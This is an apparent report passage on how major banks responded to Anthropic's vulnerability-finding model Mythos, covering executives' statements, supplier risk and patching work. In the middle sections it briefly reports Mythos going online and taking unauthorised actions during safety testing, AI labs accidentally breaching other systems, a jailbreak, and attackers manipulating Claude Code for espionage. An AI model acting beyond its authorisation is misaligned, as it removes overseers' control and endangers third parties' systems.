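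### What Deutsche Bank told its shareholders

Nine days after his remarks, Sewing presented the bank's first-quarter results to analysts. According to the transcript published by Deutsche Bank (2026), neither he nor the finance chief, Raja Akram, mentioned Mythos, Anthropic or cyber risk, and none of the 14 analysts who asked questions raised these subjects. By contrast, UBS's chief executive discussed Mythos on his bank's results call the same day.

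The executives talked plenty about other risks. Akram said the bank had set aside an extra €90 million against loan losses because of the conflict in the Middle East, and Sewing supported the decision, citing "a little bit of history in risk management". A bank can make such provisions for loans that may go bad, but not for a cyberattack that has not happened. It does hold capital against operational failures in general, but Akram mentioned changes in that capital only briefly, as a refinement of the method.

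Sewing and Akram discussed AI as a way to save money and serve clients. One analyst asked how the bank was using it and whether the gains exceeded the costs. Sewing described technology that would give tailored investment advice to 19 million retail customers, too many to meet individually. Akram said later in the call that using AI throughout the bank could cut costs by more than its plan for 2028 had assumed. When an analyst asked what the bank's planned investment of €900 million that year was for, they listed new wealth managers and investment bankers, technology for the private bank and back offices, automation of compliance checks, and AI. They did not list protection against attacks, which may have its own budget.

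Sewing's speech for the annual general meeting on 28 May does not mention Mythos or cyber risk either. The bank published the text, *Annual General Meeting* (Sewing, 2026), on 19 May, six days after Elderson had urged banks to act. Sewing did note that AI was developing "at a much faster pace than originally anticipated", which is close to what worried Venkatakrishnan, but he saw this as a reason to expect more than the €2 billion of savings the bank had announced in November. His examples of what AI could do were a digital assistant for retail customers, loan decisions in a fraction of the time, and quicker credit and compliance checks.

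Sewing said in the speech that the bank's work on its "controls" had cost more than €7 billion since 2019. This is probably not the "tremendous amount of work" he had mentioned in April, because on that call he described the bank's long effort to satisfy regulators mainly in terms of financial crime, compliance and checks on customers' identity. These help a bank turn away money launderers but do little to stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in its software. The bank may well spend a lot on cyber defence, but Sewing gave shareholders no figure for it on either occasion.

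### Cyber risk as the "number one priority"

Deutsche Bank's clearest statement came from Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, who had joined the management board that year as technology chief. She told Reuters that managing cyber risk was "my number one priority". The bank was spending "a lot of resources and budget" on protecting itself from new technologies and threats, she said in CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, published on 26 October.

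This is much stronger than keeping the matter in mind in daily risk management. But a technology chief is expected to worry about security, and Deverdun was responding to the debate over whether AI was developing too fast and did not mention Mythos. Much had also happened since April. cash.ch's *Deutsche Bank macht sich fit für die «KI-Ökonomie»*, a German version of the same interview, pointed to a series of attacks by out-of-control AI models and to security flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in a widely used programming language. Her remark could mean that the bank had become more worried over the summer, but it could equally describe a priority that Sewing had not discussed in public.

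Deverdun also described ADA, an internal platform the bank uses to develop and monitor AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). ADA lets the bank switch between AI models, which is a useful precaution after the June shutdown, but it does not give the bank a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

Deutsche Bank plans to spend more than €2.5 billion on technology between 2026 and 2028, while JPMorgan has budgeted $20 billion for 2026 alone. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the German version describes Deutsche Bank's figure as investment in expanding its systems, which may exclude the cost of running them. JPMorgan still has far more money for repairs, and it had access to Claude Mythos from the first day.

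No public evidence shows whether Deutsche Bank was as prepared as its chief executive suggested. The leak of some 15 million internal documents in November is a poor test of the bank's defences against outside attackers. Two whistleblowers had copied the files, according to Sega's *Изтичане на документи от "Дойче банк" замеси и Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report.

Deutsche Bank's older systems are a better reason for doubt. In 2015 Sewing's predecessor called them "disjointed, cumbersome and far too often just plain incompatible". The bank has made some progress since, but in October it was still merging and modernising numerous software platforms, some of them outdated.

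## JPMorgan Chase: Jamie Dimon's statements from April to October

JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and could test Mythos on its own systems, which Venkatakrishnan's and Sewing's banks could not. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke about the model repeatedly between April and October, and his statements seem to vary a good deal. In April he told investors that banks were "rather well protected", in May he called Mythos "very high risk", and in October he said the risks had increased tenfold.

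Most of these remarks are compatible, because some were about the defences of Dimon's bank and others were about its suppliers or the danger to everyone. His claim that the problem is temporary is harder to defend. The ten-fold figure fits some measures of what the models can do, but the attacks on banks reported by early December don't support it.

### The shareholder letter and the April call

In his *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* of 6 April, the day before Anthropic announced the model, Dimon (2026) wrote that cyber risk "remains one of our biggest risks" and that AI would "almost surely" make it worse. The passage is only a few sentences long and comes last in a list of eight large risks that starts with geopolitics. Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks* overstated its emphasis, reporting that the letter named cybersecurity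 as the top priority.

The letter was less prophetic than its timing suggests. The magazine Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March after a leak, according to *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics* (Pringle, 2026). Anthropic named JPMorgan as a partner the day after the letter, so some people at the bank must already have known about Mythos. Dimon also wrote in the letter that the new risks from AI were "manageable" if companies, regulators and governments prepared for them. He feared that governments would either overreact to the first serious incident and regulate away useful innovation, or fail to learn from the incident.

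By the first-quarter results call on 14 April, the bank was testing the model. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Dimon said JPMorgan was "very well protected", citing its spending, experts and constant contact with the government, but that AI had "made it worse, it's made it harder". He called banks in general "rather well protected", but added that this "doesn't mean everything that banks rely on is that well protected".

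Dimon had better grounds for confidence than Sewing, but he also had reasons to sound confident. He was talking to investors, and in his letter a week earlier he had complained that capital rules for operational risk gave banks no credit for reducing that risk. He was unlikely to describe JPMorgan's defences as weak while making that argument.

He also said on the call that Mythos "does create additional vulnerabilities", which is loose wording because the model mostly finds flaws that programmers left in software years ago. JPMorgan had presumably been running software with such flaws for years while considering itself very well protected.

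### What banks rely on

Dimon's caveat about "everything that banks rely on" is about third-party risk, which comes from exchanges and payment networks as well as software suppliers. The bank can test its own payment program with Mythos and repair what it finds. It usually can't do that with a program that runs on a supplier's computers, because the supplier holds the code. *Much ado about Mythos* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026), a newsletter from the research firm Evident, connected the remark with an open letter that Pat Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, had written a year earlier.

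In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025) objected to the way the industry now sells software as a service, where the program runs on the supplier's machines and customers use it over the internet. Customers often can't get the software in any other form, and they depend heavily on a few large suppliers. A break-in at one of these suppliers can quickly affect all its customers, whereas a break-in at one customer did not automatically expose the others when each ran its own copy behind its own defences.

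Opet was just as worried about how these services connect to a bank. Banks used to keep their websites and other outward-facing systems apart from the internal systems that hold their data, but many modern services now connect directly to those internal systems. His example is an AI tool that organises calendars. The tool needs to read the staff's email, so the bank gives it a token, a kind of digital pass. An attacker who steals the token from the calendar company can then read the bank's email without breaching the bank's own defences. The calendar company also has suppliers, and the bank may not know who they are.

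Opet wrote that JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents over three years and that the bank had had to isolate some of those suppliers. Greenberg mentions two cases from 2024 in *JPMorgan CISO Calls for ‘Urgent’ Overhaul of Third-party Vendor Security*. One was a problem with a supplier's software that affected more than 450,000 people. The other was the CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bank that now installs its suppliers' patches in days instead of weeks has less time to catch a faulty update.

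Opet asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products and to deliver software with safe settings on by default. He also wanted them to show continuously, rather than in an annual check, that their protections worked. He urged other customers to reject risky connections until suppliers offered something better. JPMorgan is big enough to make such demands, but a small bank has little bargaining power with a large software company.

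Mythos can help with part of this, since the suppliers in Glasswing can use it to remove flaws from their own code. But an attacker with a stolen token is using a permission the bank granted on purpose, and scanning the bank's code won't remove it. The bank has to redesign the connection, which requires knowing that it exists. Mousavizadeh and Ayles expected big banks to spend time just mapping which suppliers were connected to what.

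### Barnum and Cembalest

Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, was calmer than Dimon about Mythos on the April call. In Constellation Research's paraphrase, he said that new models would clearly bring both opportunities and risks for cybersecurity. He added that the threat was getting more attention, but that new technology and its effects on security had long been a theme at the bank.

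Buck Rogers, a former security chief of the Bank of England, went further, telling Mousavizadeh and Ayles that Mythos "hasn't actually changed the cyber risk at all. It's just changed the tempo". But a bank's risk depends on the tempo, because monthly patching is tolerable only while attackers need weeks to write an exploit.

Michael Cembalest, a strategist in JPMorgan's asset management business, was more sceptical about Anthropic than about the danger. Anthropic had called Mythos its best aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as its makers intend, but had also said that Mythos probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had made. In J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Misanthropic* (2026), his note of 13 April, Cembalest called this a "staggering contradiction" and wrote that "sometimes arsonists also sell fire extinguishers".

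Both statements can be true, since a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does. The joke works better as a comment on Anthropic's business, because the company warned of a danger that its own product had increased and offered the same product as protection. That gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't make the warning false. Cembalest himself wrote that a new phase in the race between patching and hacking had begun.

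JPMorgan got the model before most of its competitors, and Dimon appeared at an Anthropic event in May. The bank also uses its security expertise to attract business. Dimon's shareholder letter promoted a service that connects important clients with the bank's in-house specialists, including those in cybersecurity. These interests justify some scepticism about his praise for Anthropic's cautious release, but less about his worry over cyber risk, because he had expressed that worry a week earlier at an event unrelated to Anthropic.

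### How long is "temporary"?

That earlier event was a conference that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund held in Oslo on 28 April. Asked about his top concerns, Dimon immediately answered "Cyber" and explained that attackers would get better at finding vulnerabilities. Pringle points out that Dimon had for years named geopolitics as the greatest risk to the world economy. It still came first in his letter three weeks before the conference. In Oslo he also warned that the Western alliance could break apart in the longer term. Putting cyber first makes sense if he considered that risk urgent but temporary.

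He said as much on 5 May, when he shared a stage in New York with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* contrasted the phrase in its title with Dimon's April call, which it presented as playing down the danger. That is a little unfair, since he had said on the call that AI made the problem worse. Banking Dive reported that at the New York event he called the cyber risk from AI "a temporary thing" in a "transitory period".

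The two outlets also disagree about what Dimon wanted from Anthropic. He said the right thing was to give people a chance to study the model, understand the vulnerabilities and make plans. American Banker read this as praise for what Anthropic had done, while Banking Dive read it as a demand for more information. Praise seems more likely, given the setting and Dimon's later support for a restricted release.

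Dimon thought JPMorgan could probably handle the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so", and he wanted the big banks to work together on patching the open-source software they all use. That year ends around May 2027, so it is too early to judge his estimate. An unnamed banker had given Mousavizadeh and Ayles a roughly similar figure in April, saying that tests of the model had already turned up a year's worth of updates and patches.

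Amodei gave a tighter timetable on the same panel. He estimated that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to twelve months behind, and said this was roughly how long the world had to fix the flaws. If his timetable and the one for JPMorgan's repairs were both right, the bank would finish around the time Chinese developers caught up with the April model, or a little later. Most banks would take longer because they have less money and started later. Amodei's three-month estimate proved too long, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber two days after the panel, though only to approved users.

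"Temporary" is also hard to reconcile with Venkatakrishnan's argument that each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. For example, Amodei said in New York that Anthropic's previous model had found about 30 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Mythos had found almost 300. If the next model finds more in the software a bank uses, the bank will have to start again just as it finishes its year of repairs.

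Dimon could still be right in the long run. Amodei expects AI to help programmers write code that is more secure from the start, and a program contains a limited number of serious flaws. But banks would have to replace much of their old code to get the full benefit, and that takes far longer than a year.

### "Ballistic missiles"

On 15 July, Dimon spoke at the Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit, on a panel with President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He called Mythos's risks a "real issue" that the government was on top of, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic’s Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’* (2026). FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’* quotes him as saying the release had to be controlled "because you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos basically".

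Dimon was rejecting the idea that the government had limited the release to keep small banks out. He said the limits were meant to prevent the damage that a wide release could do. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had said in the spring that banks of all sizes were concerned about access, Banking Dive reported.

The comparison is fair only in that a single person with Mythos might do harm that used to require a skilled team. Otherwise it is misleading. Nobody can use a missile to find weak spots in their own defences, but JPMorgan was using Mythos to do that, and small banks wanted it for the same reason. Dimon could also accept the limits more easily than small banks could, because JPMorgan already had access.

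Dimon's position had shifted a little since April, when he wrote in his letter that overreacting to a first serious incident would be one of the worst mistakes. In July, on a panel with the president, he defended the government's limits, even though the June order had followed a single report of a jailbreak.

### Ten times the risk

On 6 October Dimon told Bloomberg TV that the risks from AI "went up 10-fold after Mythos". Bloomberg's *‘Legitimate concern’* (2026) gives no measurement to support the figure, and its headline applies it to cyber risk as a whole. That is a broader claim, because cyber risk also includes the many attacks on banks that don't need advanced AI.

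By then Dimon was also talking about the danger of AI models acting without permission. During safety testing earlier in the year, Mythos had gone onto the internet and taken actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted accidentally breaching other organisations' systems while testing their models. Dimon mentioned "the agents and Mythos" when he called the downside of AI "a legitimate concern". But he said he was "not going to get hysterical" over whether the threat was existential, and that people were getting to work on fixing the problem.

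A ten-fold increase would not contradict what Dimon said in April about JPMorgan's defences. If a well-protected bank had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious break-in each year, a ten-fold increase would make it one in 100, which is much worse but still fairly low. Nobody can measure this chance directly, so the ten-fold figure has to be compared with things people can count.

Dimon's ten-fold figure matches the increase in Firefox vulnerabilities that Amodei described in May, from about 30 to almost 300. Dimon was on the panel with Amodei at the time and may have had that comparison in mind, though there is no way to tell. But in Anthropic's April test on the same browser, Mythos produced about ninety times as many working attacks as the previous model. Both comparisons show what Anthropic could do with its model on one program, not how often criminals succeed against banks.

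The number of recorded vulnerabilities is a poor measure too, because it rises when defenders search harder. On 2 December Microsoft researchers described 266 previously unknown vulnerabilities they had found with AI, according to Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026). These raised the total, but all of them now have patches, and anyone who has installed the patches is safer than before. Attackers also use only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. A bank should care most about the ones attackers use in software it runs.

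### Attacks on banks

Actual break-ins are better evidence, and several financial firms suffered them in the weeks before Khaleej Times published its article on 5 December. On 1 December attackers struck BRED Banque Populaire, a French cooperative bank, and exposed customers' personal data and account numbers. The bank shut down its online banking and mobile app and began to restore them two days later. Best Egg, an American online lender, disclosed on 24 November that thieves had taken identity details and the numbers of accounts used for loan repayments. In Singapore, thieves stole customer data from Azalea Investment Management and UOB Kay Hian, though both firms said their assets were safe.

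The article's headline is about AI, but the article does not tie any of these four cases to AI, let alone to Mythos. Another of its examples dates from March 2023, three years before Anthropic announced the model. A business of Bendigo and Adelaide Bank in Australia had 1,598 accounts with the password 123456, and intruders got into about 257 of them. The case was back in the news because the bank was fined A$8 million in November.

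The evidence that AI is speeding up break-ins comes from outside banking. On 13 November the FBI reported that some intruders using ARTEX, an AI-powered attack framework, had gained privileged access to a system in under three hours. Khaleej Times mentions no bank among the victims and no link between ARTEX and Mythos. Criminals and spies were already using AI before April. In September 2025 Anthropic identified an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets worldwide, in which the attackers had manipulated its programming tool Claude Code. Pringle recounts that they succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

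None of this proves Dimon wrong. A bank often can't tell which tools an intruder used, and the article appeared only four days after the attack on BRED. Banks with early access to Mythos may also have fixed some of the vulnerabilities that attackers would otherwise have found. But four data breaches in a few weeks are not evidence of a ten-fold increase, because financial firms had similar breaches long before Mythos existed.

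## Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and BNY: what they told investors

Several other large American banks reported first-quarter results in the same week as Dimon's April call: Goldman Sachs on Monday 13 April, Citigroup on Tuesday, Morgan Stanley on Wednesday and BNY on Thursday. BNY, formerly the Bank of New York Mellon, mainly holds and administers investments for other institutions. Bessent and Powell had met bank chiefs about Mythos the week before. Analysts had seen the headlines, and some wanted to know how much more dangerous the model made banking and what the banks were doing about it.

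### What an executive can say on such a call

Anyone can listen to an earnings call, including attackers. A chief executive can safely say that the bank has Mythos and is spending more on defence, and can name the companies helping it. It would be reckless to describe a flaw that the bank hasn't fixed, and many of the flaws will be in suppliers' software, which the supplier has to patch first. Even a count of the flaws would be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean bad software or a thorough search. American banks also aren't allowed to disclose what their examiners tell them in confidence.

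Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalo Luchetti, Citigroup's finance chief, declined to comment on the Washington meeting and said only that AI was a new and evolving threat that the bank had to keep adapting to. David Solomon of Goldman and Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley both discussed the meeting and said they had been in Washington anyway for a regular gathering of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight largest American banks. Solomon added that the group had discussed cyber risk with the Treasury before. Their account may be true, but it made an urgent summons sound routine.

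The banks were also lobbying over new capital rules that week. Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, complained on her call that regulators were counting operational risk twice, so she, like Dimon, had a reason not to dwell on weak defences.

### Goldman Sachs: more investment, no figure

Solomon said Goldman had Mythos and was working closely with Anthropic and its security vendors. He said the bank was "hyper-aware" of what the new models could do and was adding to its defences with help from the government and the AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) presented this as a response to the regulators' warning, but Solomon described it as part of work Goldman had been doing for years.

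Solomon said that the bank was "accelerating" its investment in this area. That was a more specific commitment than Pick or Vince made that week, but he gave no amount. Banking Dive reported that Goldman's quarterly operating expenses rose 14% from a year earlier to $10.43 billion, largely because of transaction costs and pay. The quarter ended a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, so any spending in response would show up in later results.

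Denis Coleman, the finance chief, said Goldman was also speeding up its move to the cloud and improving its data quality, both to get more out of AI. Moving to the cloud can help security if the bank switches off old systems as it goes, but it also makes the bank more dependent on the cloud provider.

Goldman had already brought Claude into its accounting and compliance work earlier in the year, according to Observer's *Wall Street CEOs' First Reactions to Anthropic's Mythos*. Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported that Goldman had also hired Archana Vemulapalli from the chipmaker AMD, partly to manage its dealings with the leading AI companies. These ties make Solomon's account of close cooperation believable. They also let Goldman ask Anthropic for help directly while British and German banks were still asking for access.

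### Morgan Stanley: "our friend" and "gloves up"

Pick said "AI is our friend" when an analyst asked about investors' fear that AI would hurt the bank's wealth management business. He replied that it would make financial advisers more productive, and he brought up Mythos himself as a tool the bank was using to improve its infrastructure. The line was widely repeated, and without that context it can sound complacent about hackers.

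Mike Mayo, an analyst at Wells Fargo, later asked how much the cyber risk had grown, what extra steps Morgan Stanley was taking and, if Pick was allowed to disclose it, what the bank had learned from the model. Pick said that if the "quality and muscularity of the model" was raising the risk for everyone, the bank needed to "get our gloves up and take it to another level". He didn't say what the bank had learned or what the next level would involve. He then returned to the benefits of AI, which he thought people shouldn't dismiss.

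Pick also said Morgan Stanley was working with the "beta version" of Mythos. But the same day, a spokesperson said the bank was not part of the group with which Anthropic was sharing the model, according to American Banker's *AI is our friend*.

The "beta version" was Mythos Preview, which Pick called by its official name later in the call. JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic had named as a member of Project Glasswing. Morgan Stanley most likely got the model separately, after the launch. *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic's Mythos as US urges testing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star on 13 April, said that other large banks had gained access or expected it within days. S&P Global wrote in May that Morgan Stanley, Goldman and BNY had gained access since the launch. Pick and the spokesperson may therefore both have been right, because the bank could use the model without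 belonging to Project Glasswing.

Press reports blurred this distinction. WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley participating in Anthropic’s Claude Mythos testing* counted the bank among the "select few" with access, while Observer described other Wall Street banks as members of Glasswing. On 24 April, nine days after Pick's call, Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) still wrote that Morgan Stanley "reportedly" had the model. Being a Glasswing partner made little difference to testing in April, but it may have mattered in June, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners. It is unclear whether Morgan Stanley had joined by then.

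### Citigroup: defence as "issue avoidance"

Fraser did not mention Mythos on her call, and no analyst asked about it, according to the transcript published by Citi (2026). Mayo instead asked whether Citigroup planned to buy another bank and what was left to do in its long overhaul of controls and technology.

Her remarks about defence came in answer to the last analyst, who wanted to know how spending on AI would raise the bank's returns. Fraser divided the bank's work on AI into four "buckets":

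- business strategy, including new revenue and better service for clients
- productivity, mainly by simplifying and automating manual processes
- defence against cyberattacks, fraud and money laundering, along with general risk management
- the long-term effects on staff and the skills they need

She linked the first two to higher revenue or lower costs. She called the third "issue avoidance", a fair description of why security is hard to explain to shareholders. If the spending works, no incident occurs, and the bank can't easily show that one would have occurred without it. Cyber defence was only one of several items in that third category. Citigroup was reportedly testing Mythos by then, so her remarks don't mean the bank was ignoring it.

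Fraser may also have been careful because Citigroup was still under orders from its regulators to fix weaknesses in its controls and data. She said on the call that the regulators would decide when to lift the orders. She reported that 90% of the overhaul was at or near its goal and that the bank had replaced many separate technology platforms with single ones. Fewer platforms mean fewer things to patch, although a flaw in a shared platform can affect more of the bank's business.

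### BNY: a predictable surprise

Robin Vince of BNY was the most direct of the four about using the model. "We have Mythos in-house. We're running it," he told Mayo, who had said he was struggling to judge the size of the new risk. BNY was also using an early version of a tool OpenAI had announced a couple of days before, presumably GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to the transcript from MarketBeat (2026). The April press reports naming the banks with Mythos had omitted BNY.

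Vince called Mythos an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", but in the same answer he said AI was improving exponentially, so people would inevitably be surprised by when it made a sudden jump. He said the bank had to work constantly to stay ahead. Venkatakrishnan drew much the same conclusion in Washington the next day, in gloomier language.

Calling Mythos predictable is easy in hindsight. A bank that saw it coming should have finished more repairs by April, and Vince didn't claim that BNY had. He gave Mayo no estimate of the risk and said bad actors could use AI against every industry.

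He told another analyst that a company relying on one AI supplier takes a real risk on the price it will have to pay. Relying on one supplier is a risk for security too, as the June shutdown showed.

### A tool for defenders too

Vince described AI as a "superpower" that people could use for good or evil, and said BNY was using it for good. Jacobo Díaz García, finance chief of the Spanish bank Bankinter, made a similar argument on his bank's results call on 23 April, saying Mythos might be a new tool for attackers, "but it's also a new tool for the defenders".

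There is a good case for this. A bank can give the model its own source code, which an outside attacker often doesn't have. It can also run the model for weeks without having to hide it. When the bank finds and fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it to get in. Anthropic had also given the model to defenders first, and the big American banks have the money to use it. BNY's budget for all its technology is $4 billion, according to Barchart's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From BNY’s Q1 Earnings Call*. Morgan Stanley took in more than $21 billion of revenue in the second quarter, Pick announced in July, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Morgan Stanley Earnings Call* (2026).

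The early results support the first half of the argument. Anthropic reported that its initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and only defenders who have the tool get the advantage. Díaz García's own bank is in the eurozone, where banks still had no access two weeks after he spoke.

### Why some specialists were less confident

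Buck Rogers, the former Bank of England security chief who said that Mythos had changed only the tempo of cyber risk, warned Mousavizadeh and Ayles that "organizations aren't built to keep up with that tempo." José Manuel de la Chica, who heads AI research at the Spanish bank Santander, wrote the same week that the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it had "collapsed" from months to minutes.

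"Minutes" is probably too short as a general rule, going by Anthropic's tests, but many banks would need more than a day to install a patch.

They object that finding a flaw first helps a bank only if it can also fix it first. Suppose a bank can repair 100 flaws a month, and Mythos finds 1,200 in the first week. The bank will need a year to fix them, even if the model finds nothing more, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one that is still unfixed. These invented figures fit the unnamed banker's remark in April about a year's worth of patches. More computing power won't speed up the repairs if each one has to wait for someone to test, approve and schedule it.

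Radi El Haj, who runs RS2, a company that sells payment technology to banks, also told S&P Global that reaction time mattered most because there would always be attacks. He wanted banks to modernise their platforms and automate more of their response. RS2 could benefit if banks followed this advice, but the advice does address the problem Rogers described.

A bank can reduce the problem by fixing the most exposed systems first and isolating others until they can be patched. AI can also help write and test the patches. Early access to Mythos is still much less useful to a bank that repairs slowly, but the objection doesn't show that defenders will lose. Solomon, Pick and Vince mainly cited tools, money and determination in their answers. They are not quoted as saying how long their banks took to install an urgent patch. Investors could have used a bank-wide average to judge whether early access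 was helping, and it would have been of little use to attackers.

Mousavizadeh and Ayles argued that whatever slows a bank in fixing vulnerabilities will also slow it in profiting from AI. If so, Morgan Stanley can't treat the cost of its "gloves" as separate from the productivity Pick promised.

### Citigroup in July

Fraser had promised more detail on AI at Citigroup's investor day on 7 May. But neither she nor Luchetti mentioned Mythos or cyber risk on the second-quarter call on 14 July (Citi, 2026). The analysts didn't raise them either, although the US government had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 only two weeks earlier. By then nearly nine in ten of the bank's employees were using its AI tools. Citi has since promoted its membership of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure on its website, with Fraser speaking about collaboration in the AI era.

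On the July call, Citigroup said spending on the overhaul of its controls and technology had peaked at $3.3 billion and was now falling. Fraser said the decline was helping to pay for an additional $5 billion of investment in the bank's businesses. She and Luchetti did not say how much, if any, would go to cyber defence.

Mayo asked whether the extra investment planned for the second half of the year was for "defense" or "offense", and Fraser replied that it was "100% on the offense". They were discussing whether the bank was still restructuring or had started to grow, so Fraser was not choosing to neglect security. But Mayo had mentioned legacy systems as one possible use of the money, and Fraser talked only about growth and returns.

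## What the tests found and how the repair work changed

The American bank chiefs who had access to Mythos in April did not tell investors what it had found. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) gave a first account on 12 May. It relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment on the banks' findings.

### Many minor flaws

One person who knew the findings told Reuters that Mythos was turning up several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities, ranked low to moderate. It isn't clear whether that range describes each bank or all of them together. The article's opening sentence mentions only "scores" of weaknesses, perhaps meaning the urgent ones. A few large banks evidently had many new findings at once, most of them not very dangerous individually.

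Other Glasswing partners had more alarming results. Anthropic reported on 22 May that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. The difference may be real, since a flaw deep inside a bank sits behind several layers of defence, but people close to a bank also have reason to call its flaws minor.

A source at one major bank told Reuters that the findings were putting pressure on banks to upgrade software that its makers would soon stop supporting. Alenka Grealish of the research firm Celent said in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that models like Mythos can read COBOL, the old programming language of many core banking systems, and quickly work out how to attack these systems. Break-ins to them have been rare, perhaps partly because few attackers know COBOL.

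Mythos also helped a partner bank, which Anthropic did not name, detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls rather than exploiting flawed code.

### How minor flaws add up

Several of Reuters' sources said Mythos was expert at chaining lower-risk vulnerabilities into a high-risk one. That makes it risky for banks to rank flaws one at a time and repair the worst first, as they usually do, because low-ranked flaws may go unrepaired for months.

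An office building might have a side gate that doesn't latch, a cupboard that nobody locks and a master key hanging inside it. An inspector who looked at each problem separately might call all three minor, even though together they let a stranger open every door.

Chains of flaws are older than AI. Insurance Journal cited Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. But chains are hard for people to find because there are so many possible combinations. A list of 1,000 minor flaws contains 499,500 possible pairs, and far more chains of three or four. Most of the flaws are unrelated, and checking which ones do connect is tedious for a person, but a model can keep trying combinations.

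One advantage for the defender is that repairing any link breaks the chain. In the office building, a new latch on the gate closes that route even if the key stays where it is. A bank can start with the link easiest to repair, which helps if another link is in a legacy system. It still has to deal with the other links eventually, because they may be part of a different chain.

### From choosing the code to installing the patch

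The banks have said little about how they organise this work, but security firms and Anthropic have described the steps. A bank first has to choose which code to examine. NCC Group's *Mythos* (2026), a security company's notes from a briefing in April, recommends starting with systems reachable from the internet and the suppliers' components they rely on. This requires an accurate inventory of these, which many organisations don't have. A bank also needs the inventory when someone announces a flaw in a common component. PYMNTS's *Critical Java Vulnerability Raises New Security Concerns for Banks* (2026) reported on 23 November that authorities had urged banks, for the second time in a month, to look for a critical flaw in widely used software.

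Before running the model, engineers need a harness, the software that gives the model the code, the tools and a safe place to test its guesses, and then collects the results. David Brauchler of NCC Group warned that a poor harness produces poor results however good the model is. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use Mythos before it started looking for bugs. In late May Anthropic began offering its own harness to qualifying customers on request, which should save others some of that work.

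Next, someone has to confirm that each finding is real. Anthropic has six outside security firms do this for the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix.

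Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, got worse results. Of the five findings he received, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a critical review published by the security firm VulnCheck, describes his case. Five findings are too few to judge the model by, but they show why a bank needs to check its findings before sending them to the repair team.

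The bank then ranks what is left. In April, Anthropic's contractors had mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings. Garrity found much less agreement between Claude and the people who maintain the software. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may prefer a lower rating for their own code, but they also know how people use it. A bank similarly knows what its own systems are for, such as which servers handle payments, and the model can't easily determine this.

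Ranking vulnerabilities well could save a lot of work. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. But nobody knows in advance which ones attackers will choose, and chaining vulnerabilities together makes it harder to guess.

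A company can repair flaws quickly when it owns the code. Anthropic's Claude Security finds flaws and suggests fixes, and in its first three weeks customers used it with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Repairs to open-source software took longer. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

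Testing is harder to speed up. Tal Kollender, who runs the security company Remedio, told American Banker that patches sometimes contain vulnerabilities of their own. A bank that installs a patch too fast may have to remove it and stay exposed until the supplier issues another. NCC Group suggests approving simple, easily reversed changes quickly and giving a full review to changes that affect important connections or a system's design, so that the difficult repairs don't hold up the easy ones.

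Finally, the bank has to install the patch on every affected machine. If customers use a system day and night, the bank may have to wait for a suitable hour and get permission to interrupt the service.

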